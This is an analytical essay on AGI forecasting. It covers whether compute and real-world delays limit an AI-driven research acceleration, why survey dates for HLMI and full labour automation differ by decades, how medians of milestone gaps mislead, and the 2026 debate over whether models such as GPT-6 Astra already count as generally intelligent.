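AI researchers would need compute to test their ideas. Economists often combine labor and compute with the same generalized mean that describes weak links. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, with an exponent of −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as it is now. The limit is very sensitive to the exponent p. If labor and compute have equal weight, it is 2<sup>−1/p</sup>, which is 32 for p = −0.2, about 6 for −0.4 and 1,024 for −0.1.

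*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how well labor can replace compute and got opposite answers from two models. In the basic model, labor replaces compute easily, so a shortage of compute wouldn't stop an acceleration. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, so extra researchers achieve little without extra compute.

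People who expect an explosion reply that AI could learn more from small experiments or choose research that needs fewer experiments. Even if the speedup were limited to 30-fold, ten years of software progress would take four months. The objection is much stronger if the true limit is closer to twofold or threefold.

Scarce data may matter less for AI research than for other work. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. This shortage matters less where models can practice on checkable problems, as in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research also allows such practice, because an AI can change a training method and measure whether it worked. Biology often requires slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

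Some steps also take time however many researchers are available. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity won't double in ten minutes no matter how many engineers join the team. The engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes, but Trammell expects this to raise the limit on how fast research can go once, rather than remove it.

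Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if each round of AI improving AI takes a fixed time, ability may grow faster and faster but can't become infinite by any particular date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves the same for a mathematical model with a fixed delay before each improvement goes into use. But ASI doesn't require infinite ability. With three-month rounds, a company could get from Automated Coder to ASI in a year if four rounds were enough. It could also improve a model between rounds without retraining it from scratch.

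The improvement loop for hardware is much slower. Ord estimates that it takes seconds to redesign the software around a model, months to improve how a model is trained, and decades to develop a successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains will probably run out unless the slower loops also produce improvements. Lifland is more optimistic and thinks automating hardware research and production could make a substantial difference within a year or so.

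### Abilities that research skill doesn't supply

Even a very strong feedback loop in AI research might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing AI systems for benchmarks, from the broad ones that most paid work requires. The loop needs only the narrow abilities to keep going. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make AI as capable as a person at everything, because training may stop helping where no algorithm can reliably rate the results.

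Learning from practice may be one of the remaining gaps. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarizes a test in which leading models played the same board game 30 times and didn't improve. Kokotajlo agrees that continual learning and learning from few examples are plausible weaknesses of current AI. But he thinks greatly scaled-up versions of today's systems might automate nearly all AI research without solving either problem, and that the automated researchers would then soon find new methods.

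Kokotajlo's argument works only if AI can do the research without continual learning. If running a research program requires learning over months, people will have to solve continual learning with only partial help from AI, and the acceleration will start later. Otherwise, the acceleration could bring continual learning, and every threshold that depends on it, soon after the Automated Coder.

Better methods don't remove delays in the outside world. Suppose an ability needs S years of research at today's pace, followed by W years of waiting for factories, trials or customers. If research becomes k times as fast, the ability arrives after

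S/k + W years.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Ability | Research (S) | Waiting (W) | Arrives at today's pace | Arrives with research 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better research taste | 3 years | None | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Better business strategy | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years | 2.3 years |
| Skilled manual work by robots | 4 years | 5 years | 9 years | 5.4 years |

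Faster research makes all three arrive sooner, but the gap between taste and strategy stays at two years, and the one between taste and manual work shrinks only from 6 years to 5.1. Simulations could shorten the wait, since a robot can practice many movements on a computer before anyone builds it. But they wouldn't put millions of robots on building sites, so automated research would speed up progress toward a definition based only on what AI can do much more than toward one that also requires it to be cheap.

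### Which thresholds would move together?

Automated AI research would speed up progress most on the thresholds for AI research. Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher and Superintelligent AI Researcher all involve digital work, often with measurable results, and progress on each one directly speeds up the next. If r is above 1 and compute isn't a tight limit, AI could pass all three within a year or two. Other digital fields with good automatic checks would probably benefit nearly as much.

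TED-AI could arrive soon after automated AI research if AI's other weaknesses come mainly from poor training methods, which automated researchers could improve. If they come from a lack of data or slow feedback, it would arrive later. It could still arrive before those problems were fully solved, because its definition allows a few exceptions. The definition of minimal AGI allows none, so a single persistent weakness could delay it until years after AI had overtaken the best human researchers.

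Automated AI research would speed up HLMI and full automation of labor the least, since both include physical work. It could even widen the gap between them and the Automated Coder, because AI that helps with programming is already bringing the Automated Coder closer but may do little to speed up the building of robots.

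## How far apart do forecasters place the thresholds?

The largest gap that forecasters have quantified is between two thresholds that seem almost the same, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, a difference of 69 years.

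The dates are now mostly of historical interest. The same researchers thought it would take more than ten years for AI to have a 50% chance of being able to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and AI had helped solve two within about three years. But the gap is still useful evidence about how people forecast.

### Tasks and occupations

The HLMI question was about every task and the FAOL question about every occupation. Both were about what was feasible, not what anyone would adopt, and both excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. So neither slow adoption nor a preference for human workers should explain the 69-year gap.

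Respondents may see a real difference between tasks and occupations. A nurse's job includes noticing what needs doing and deciding what can wait, and someone who pictures a "task" as an item on a list might not count those. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) blames the gap on the change of wording. Connacher Murphy, a researcher at the institute, replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. The word "every" makes Murphy's view difficult to defend, because if machines can do every task, including noticing and deciding, it is hard to say what part of the job remains.

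The other explanation is that the questions led people to think differently. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may also have led them to give earlier dates.

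Smaller changes also had large effects in the same survey. Half of the respondents estimated the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. The first group's answers put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap, which has appeared in all three of their surveys.

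| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier between the last two surveys, while the HLMI date moved only 13. A shift that large suggests that many respondents have no settled view about when the last job will be automated, so the lead-up to the question could easily change their answers by decades. The order and wording of the questions probably explain most of the gap between the two dates.

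The later date, from the FAOL questions, may rest on better-considered answers than the earlier one. A definition that covers every task depends on the hardest task. The FAOL questions made people think about the hardest job, while people who read "every task" may have imagined a typical one.

The 69-year gap also doesn't describe any particular respondent. The researchers often gave different people different versions of a question, and 1,714 people answered about HLMI but only 774 about FAOL. The gap also varies with the probability. For a 10% chance, it was only ten years, from 2027 for HLMI to 2037 for FAOL.

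### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has separate questions for "weakly general" AI, general AI and superintelligence. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a simple text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college-entrance exam) and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

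The question on general AI is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of it on another forecasting site, lists four requirements, though it may not include Metaculus's later edits:

- passing a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine
- assembling a detailed model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body
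- averaging 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solving 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

A single integrated system has to do all of this, but it needs to pass the Turing test and complete the car task only once. The exam questions come from MMLU, on which the best models averaged above 90% in 2024, so the date probably depends mainly on the other tests, especially the car task.

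Metaculus defines superintelligence as an AI that can do anything humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans. The AI can do this through other systems it designs, such as robots that play football. This definition includes physical work, unlike the definition of TED-AI.

Anthony (2020) asked forecasters, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In October 2025, their median answer was October 2027, and their median forecast for general AI was June 2033. In mid-2026, the medians were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The gap between them fell from 68 months to 38 in less than a year, almost entirely because the forecast for general AI moved earlier.

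### The expert panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier forecasts) about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. A footnote gives a different standard, which is to outperform the best people on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

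The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People who quote the 2050 date usually leave out its condition. For someone who gave the experts' median answers, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. The panel was also forecasting when a majority would agree that AGI had arrived. People already disagree about whether it has, so a majority might not agree until years after an AI met the definition.

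Bouchard's main criticism concerns a question from the panel's first survey in 2025, not this one. The question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard argued that calling this "slow" would lead people to expect more progress. Murphy replied that panelists only had to choose the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level.

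The institute had also asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of that scenario. But a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025. The 2026 question on AGI avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

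The rapid scenario also combines prize-worthy novels, new cures for cancer and AI that outcompetes any software engineer, so even a perfect forecast of the whole scenario wouldn't show how far apart those achievements will be.

### Individual forecasts

In November 2026, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Hassabis, Legg's colleague at Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years of October 2026. Earlier that year, Hassabis had said three to five years.

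Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity. His definition is much closer to what Legg calls full AGI than to minimal AGI. The two forecasts are therefore compatible, and together they suggest a gap of perhaps a year or two between minimal and full AGI. But Hassabis gave no probability, so his date may not be a median.

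In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took this to mean AI that could automate essentially all AI research, most remote scientific work and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He gave such AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

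Greenblatt also warned against assuming that powerful AI would arrive soon after AI had automated engineering at AI companies. It might arrive soon if automated engineering quickly led to automated AI research, which then fixed AI's other weaknesses. But he thought a gap of more than a year was reasonably likely, and suggested one to four years if automated research didn't close the gap quickly in this way.

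By April 2026, Greenblatt had moved his forecasts to earlier dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) uses Ajeya Cotra's parity threshold. AI reaches parity in a field when an organization would lose less by firing all its people in that field than by going back to the AI of 2020. People might still be useful at that point. Greenblatt's median for parity in AI research was early 2031. His median for parity in everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including mining and manufacturing, was late 2034.

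Scott Alexander's simpler threshold, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034.

### The forecasts side by side

| Threshold | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Central date | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | Mid-2026 | September 2027 | 25% by September 2026, 75% by November 2029 |
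| Minimal AGI | Legg | November 2026 | Before 2028 | 65% before 2028 |
| AGI (full range of human cognition) | Hassabis | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None given |
| "Powerful AI" | Greenblatt | Autumn 2025 | None given | 6% by early 2027 |
| General AI | Metaculus | Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 25% by March 2028, 75% by October 2036 |
| Parity in AI research | Greenblatt | April 2026 | Early 2031 | About 30% by the end of 2028 |
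| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander | Undated | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| TED-AI | Greenblatt | April 2026 | About mid- to late 2034 | None given |
| Parity in AI production and war | Greenblatt | April 2026 | Late 2034 | None given |
| HLMI | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AGI (non-physical work) | Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 |
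| AGI (non-physical work) | Panel experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 |
| FAOL | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |

The forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. Greenblatt's forecasts allow for ordinary regulation but mostly not for an aggressive effort to slow AI down. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) assumes that AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

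### Matching the definitions

The central dates range from 2027 to 2116, but they are much closer together when people forecast the same thing. Cotra's median for parity in AI research is early 2030, a year before Greenblatt's. Her median for parity in AI production is mid-2032, about two and a half years before his, though his definition of that milestone also includes winning wars. On the institute's panel, experts and superforecasters differ by three years on AGI.

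By contrast, the same experts gave dates 20 years apart for two different thresholds. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and they expected AGI by 2050. A reader who saw these forecasts reported separately might think they came from two groups of experts who disagreed.

However, people who use the same definition often have a lot else in common. Cotra commented on Greenblatt's 2025 essay before he published it, so their forecasts were not fully independent. Researchers with different outlooks disagree more, even about similar thresholds. Greenblatt expects TED-AI about 16 years before the panel expects AGI, even though TED-AI requires a higher level of performance, since it has to match the top experts. The panel's cost limit and its requirement that most panelists agree may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

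Comparing definitions can reveal a disagreement that similar dates hide. Legg and the Metaculus forecasters both seem to expect their thresholds around 2027. But Legg's threshold allows no failures on any mental task that people can typically do, while the Metaculus threshold, weakly general AI, involves only four tests. Legg must therefore expect much faster progress than the typical Metaculus forecaster.

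### Why the difference between medians is not the median gap

Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart. Asked how long the step between them will take, though, he would say about 1.75 years. These answers can both be right, because in general

median(B) − median(A) ≠ median(B − A),

where A and B are the dates of the two milestones.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that milestone A will take 1, 2 or 6 years, each equally likely, and that B will then take another 1, 2 or 6 years, however long A took. The median for each step is 2 years. The nine equally likely combinations put B at 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 or 12 years from now, so its median is 7. Subtracting A's median from B's gives a gap of 5 years, but the median gap is 2. The two figures differ because B arrives late if either step takes 6 years, which happens in five of the nine combinations.

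Averages don't have this problem. In the example, A arrives after 3 years on average and B after 6, so the average gap is 3 years. But forecasters seldom publish averages, partly because a small chance of a very late date can change them a lot. This also makes websites hard to compare. Manifold's copy of the general AI question once showed an expected year of 2036, several years after the median on Metaculus. Because an expected year is an average, Manifold's traders may have disagreed with Metaculus forecasters by less than that.

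Part of the difference between 3.5 and 1.75 years also arises because Greenblatt assumes, for the shorter figure, that AI reaches parity before 2035. He thinks early milestones go with short gaps, since both would result from fast progress. Someone who thinks many thresholds depend on one breakthrough, such as continual learning, might expect the opposite, that a long delay would bring the thresholds closer together.

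Medians across a group can mislead even when each member is certain. Suppose three people give these dates:

| Forecaster | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2028 | 2045 | 17 years |
| Second | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Third | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2041 | 1 year |

The medians for A and B are 11 years apart, though two of the three people expect a gap of one year. Something similar could be true of the published medians for HLMI and FAOL, which don't show how any one person would answer both questions.

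### Asking about the gap directly

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be …*, casens (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters directly how long superintelligence would take to follow. Their median was about 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in mid-2026.

Adding medians is as unreliable as subtracting them. Adding the median gap of 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. That order looks impossible, because an AI that could do everything people do would easily pass the tests for general AI. The median date for superintelligence should be later than January 2030, because the gap forecast has a long tail, with a 25% chance of more than 117 months. The forecasters may also differ, since only 357 people answered the question about the gap and about 1,900 answered the one about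 general AI.

The researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years.

| From | To | Forecast of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Superintelligence | Median 28 months, middle half of the forecast from 8 to 117 months (Metaculus, mid-2026) |
| Parity in AI research | TED-AI | Median about 21 months, if parity comes before 2035 (Greenblatt, April 2026) |
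| HLMI | AI vastly better than people at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 years (median answers of AI researchers, 2023) |

The median researcher gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within two years. This forecast is the most surprising, since one might expect a shorter wait from HLMI, which is already far beyond weak AGI. The researchers answered before AI began to do much of the work of AI research, and they may expect less from automated research than the Metaculus forecasters do. "Vastly better" may also be a higher standard than matching the best people.

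Even direct forecasts of gaps should have wide error bars, because forecasters can badly misjudge how uneven AI already is. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. By April 2026, he thought it was around 20 times as long and possibly more than 100. If horizons grow tenfold a year, AI reaches a given horizon on the easily checked tasks about 7 months earlier than on METR's if the ratio is 4, 16 months earlier if it is 20, and two years earlier if it is 100.

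## Does expert performance in many fields amount to general intelligence?

Some well-known people think AGI has already arrived, which would make forecasts of it out of date. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the most careful case for this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), concluding that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. In September, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made a similar claim about one model, GPT-6 Astra, with much less argument.

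Both claims infer from AI's expert-level results in many fields that it has passed a general threshold. The same inference is usually safe for people. Someone who writes good legal briefs can almost certainly also arrange to have a bathroom decorated, but an AI that writes good briefs may not be able to.

### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They assume that people meet it. They then reject four conditions that critics often add, which Erika Johnson summarizes in an article for the University of California:

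- Perfection. Experts make mistakes even in their own subjects.
- Mastery of every subject. No individual has it.
- A human way of working. The brain is only one kind of cognitive system.
- Superintelligence. A system can be as intelligent as people without surpassing them.

That leaves breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). The paper considers three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence because, in its view, no exact line separates systems that have general intelligence from those that lack it.

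| Tier | Evidence | Had AI reached it by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people achieve them |

For the first tier, they could point to a 2025 experiment in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the real humans. The third tier looks different now because AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The argument didn't depend on these results, but they make it harder to dismiss.

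Its last step concerns how we judge other minds. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check that they understand something. We infer it from how they talk and solve problems, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way. This is an inference to the best explanation. If a set of results would be surprising without general intelligence, the results are evidence for it. In terms of probability,

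odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(results | general intelligence) / P(results | no general intelligence).

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is generally intelligent, or odds of 1 to 4. They think a generally intelligent model would have an 80% chance of performing at expert level in many fields, and any other model a 10% chance. The first chance is 8 times the second, so seeing these results raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. A critic who also starts at 20% thinks heavy training would give even a model without general intelligence a 60% chance of the same results. The ratio is then only 1.33, and the critic's estimate rises to 25%. The two agree about what the model has done but disagree about how easily a model without general intelligence could have done it.

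### Answers to the objections

Chen and colleagues respond to ten objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes some of their answers, and readers criticize them in the comments.

The best-known objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it and so must fail on truly new problems. That prediction has done badly, since no training text contained a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A critic can say that AI's proofs combine known techniques, but most human proofs do too. One reader who thought the objection deserved more attention made a similar concession in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. The reader thought that models can only fill in gaps between things they have seen, but that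 most human work, including science, does the same.

Other critics say that language models have no internal model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a system that can predict what would happen to a full glass if someone pulled away the table has a world model, at least for glasses and tables. This standard seems too easy to meet, because answering a question about a situation is different from keeping track of the situation as it changes. Language models playing chess have sometimes lost track of the position and made illegal moves.

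The authors think general intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it sent clever radio messages, and Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that this is inconsistent, because the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it biased to insist on the human tasks that involve movement. They could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do in *Levels of AGI*, but their conclusion would then have no bearing on HLMI, which includes physical work.

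They accept that language models don't form goals of their own, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks they give little argument that general intelligence doesn't require agency. General intelligence could plausibly include forming new goals in new situations. Either way, an oracle wouldn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires a highly autonomous system.

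The reply to the objection about false statements, or "hallucinations", is that people also confidently assert false memories. But people's errors are easier to anticipate. One commenter notes that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge ends. An employer could work around a model's mistakes much more easily if its answers came with equally good warnings.

These answers defend the word "intelligence" fairly well, but they give less support to the claim that AI has passed a particular threshold. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the authors for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term people often use for something far more powerful. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so the answer to the question in the authors' title is yes in one sense and no in another.

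### Does it matter how the system works?

Several published replies object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation available. Engineers built language models to predict tokens, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain the models' behaviour. On this view, researchers would need evidence of behaviour that token prediction can't fully explain to establish AGI.

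Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that it takes a further inference to conclude that it does. In the article's view, current systems don't behave that way in some respects that matter to legal practice, such as valuing truth.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin revives an older objection on Daily Nous. In principle, a giant table could list a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin knows this but thinks the example still shows that intelligence can't simply *mean* producing the right outputs.

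Maudlin is right about the meaning, but Chen and colleagues can accept that and still use behaviour as evidence, because a table that can't exist doesn't make it more likely that a real system without intelligence would produce these results. His second point is more damaging. He says that when we judge a machine, we should consider that a large team of engineers worked to make its output look intelligent. This is the consideration behind the critic's 60% in the earlier calculation.

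The best answer to Vannacci comes from co-author Leon Bergen, whom Johnson quotes as saying of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". Engineers know the rule they used to train a model, but they mostly don't know what the trained model does between reading a question and producing a proof. Saying that the model predicts the next token explains its proof no better than saying that neurons fired explains a mathematician's proof.

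In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue from evidence about how models form judgments, as well as from principle. The paper is the longer version of their letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). It describes a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often matched, but they used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgment. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the researchers had explicitly marked the evidence as uncertain.

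Chen and colleagues can say that they never required AI to think as people do. That is a fair answer if only the method differs, but the method also affects performance on tasks outside the test. For example, two judges who agree on clear cases may disagree on unclear ones if one of them ignores uncertainty. The method therefore matters most to someone who wants to predict performance on untested work.

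Parts of this reply are already out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical results because they involved isolated problems from Erdős's list, some of which had stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. That objection would not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of economic efficiency, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That forecast concerns economic effects, which the *Nature* article treats as a possible result of intelligence, not part of its definition.

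### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet's objection would apply even if every score were accurate, because he measures how efficiently a system learns and not how skilled it is. In simplified form, his measure is

learning efficiency = (skill × difficulty of generalizing) / (built-in knowledge + experience).

Suppose two programs start with almost no built-in knowledge and become equally strong at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 2 million. The first learned 100,000 times as efficiently. If the rules change, the first might recover within hours while the second needs a vast number of new games.

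Developers can therefore reach expert performance one field at a time by paying for enough examples. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suspects that much recent progress came this way. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data.

One hope is that larger models will solve the problem, because they learn more from each example. Patel points to a limit in the usual scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size N and its amount of training data D:

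error = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>.

The scaling law has separate terms for model size and data, so even an infinitely large model would remove only the first. With the exponents from the best-known version, from DeepMind's Chinchilla model (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), making a model infinitely large would let it reach the same error with about 8.5 times less data, if it started with the most efficient balance of size and data. People learn from far less data than that. Someone who took in 30,000 tokens a day for 50 years would take in about 550 million, while leading models train on trillions. If the law holds, size alone won't close this gap, though a new training method could change the law.

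Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess because its rules don't change, but many jobs keep producing unfamiliar tasks. If a model succeeds at 95% of tasks that resemble its training and 30% of those that don't, it will score 95% on a test of only familiar tasks, but about 76% in a job where three tasks in ten are unfamiliar.

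Chollet's objection is weaker if training covers nearly everything people want done, because skill gained from training would then be enough. Such training would still be a poor way to meet any definition that includes learning new skills. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach agrees with Chollet, saying that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better despite having read less.

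### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

At a press briefing on 3 September, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman introduced GPT-6 Astra by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." A reporter asked if he was officially announcing that the company had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) ("GPT-6 is far more capable, but the industry still disagrees about AGI"), Brockman answered that the term no longer had any connection with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual idea related to the company's mission. The agreement once attached consequences to reaching AGI, but a fixed term has since replaced that trigger, so claiming AGI now has fewer consequences for the company.

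The AGI Society also quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Jensen Huang wrote that it had taken only four years to get from ChatGPT to Astra, and that AGI had arrived. But 吴 reports that shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "AGI" as extremely ill-defined and came close to calling it an irrelevant marketing term.

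Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's remark as a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked most of the features of today's phones, but it began the smartphone era. On this interpretation, no test of Astra could show Brockman was wrong, because only later events will show what the model began. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI".

The most impressive result behind these claims came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Chollet devised to measure how well AI learns. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game's rules and current state.

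Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its chosen notes and 99.9% when the software also kept its reasoning between moves (see the earlier discussion of tools). OpenAI had already found that this setting made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and long histories were condensed.

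The higher score depended on both the model, which produced the reasoning, and the harness, the surrounding software that stored it. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the harness. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs. It doesn't measure how the model would perform in every product, because many may not preserve its reasoning.

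*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the same kind of help. The accompanying competition requires entries to be open source and able to run offline, and its winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The best competition score on the older ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

These results weaken Chollet's objection. Astra could not have memorized the solution to a game it had never seen, and it learned to play in few moves. But its training counts as experience, and outsiders don't know how many similar games the training included. Its learning was also temporary. Huxiu notes that Astra discards its invented notation after each task and can't build on it in the next one.

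ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A perfect score on its test shows this for one kind of game. The organization therefore warned that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and 吴 quotes its statement that it doesn't claim Astra is AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and agreed that the score did not prove AGI. He said the key question was how robustly it would build models of unfamiliar worlds, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

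### A result is only as general as its tasks

Even a long list of successes has this limitation. Suppose researchers could draw 60 tasks at random from everything people do with their minds, and an AI passed them all. That would be good evidence that the AI could do nearly all such tasks, because an AI that could do only 95% of them would pass all 60 less than 5% of the time.

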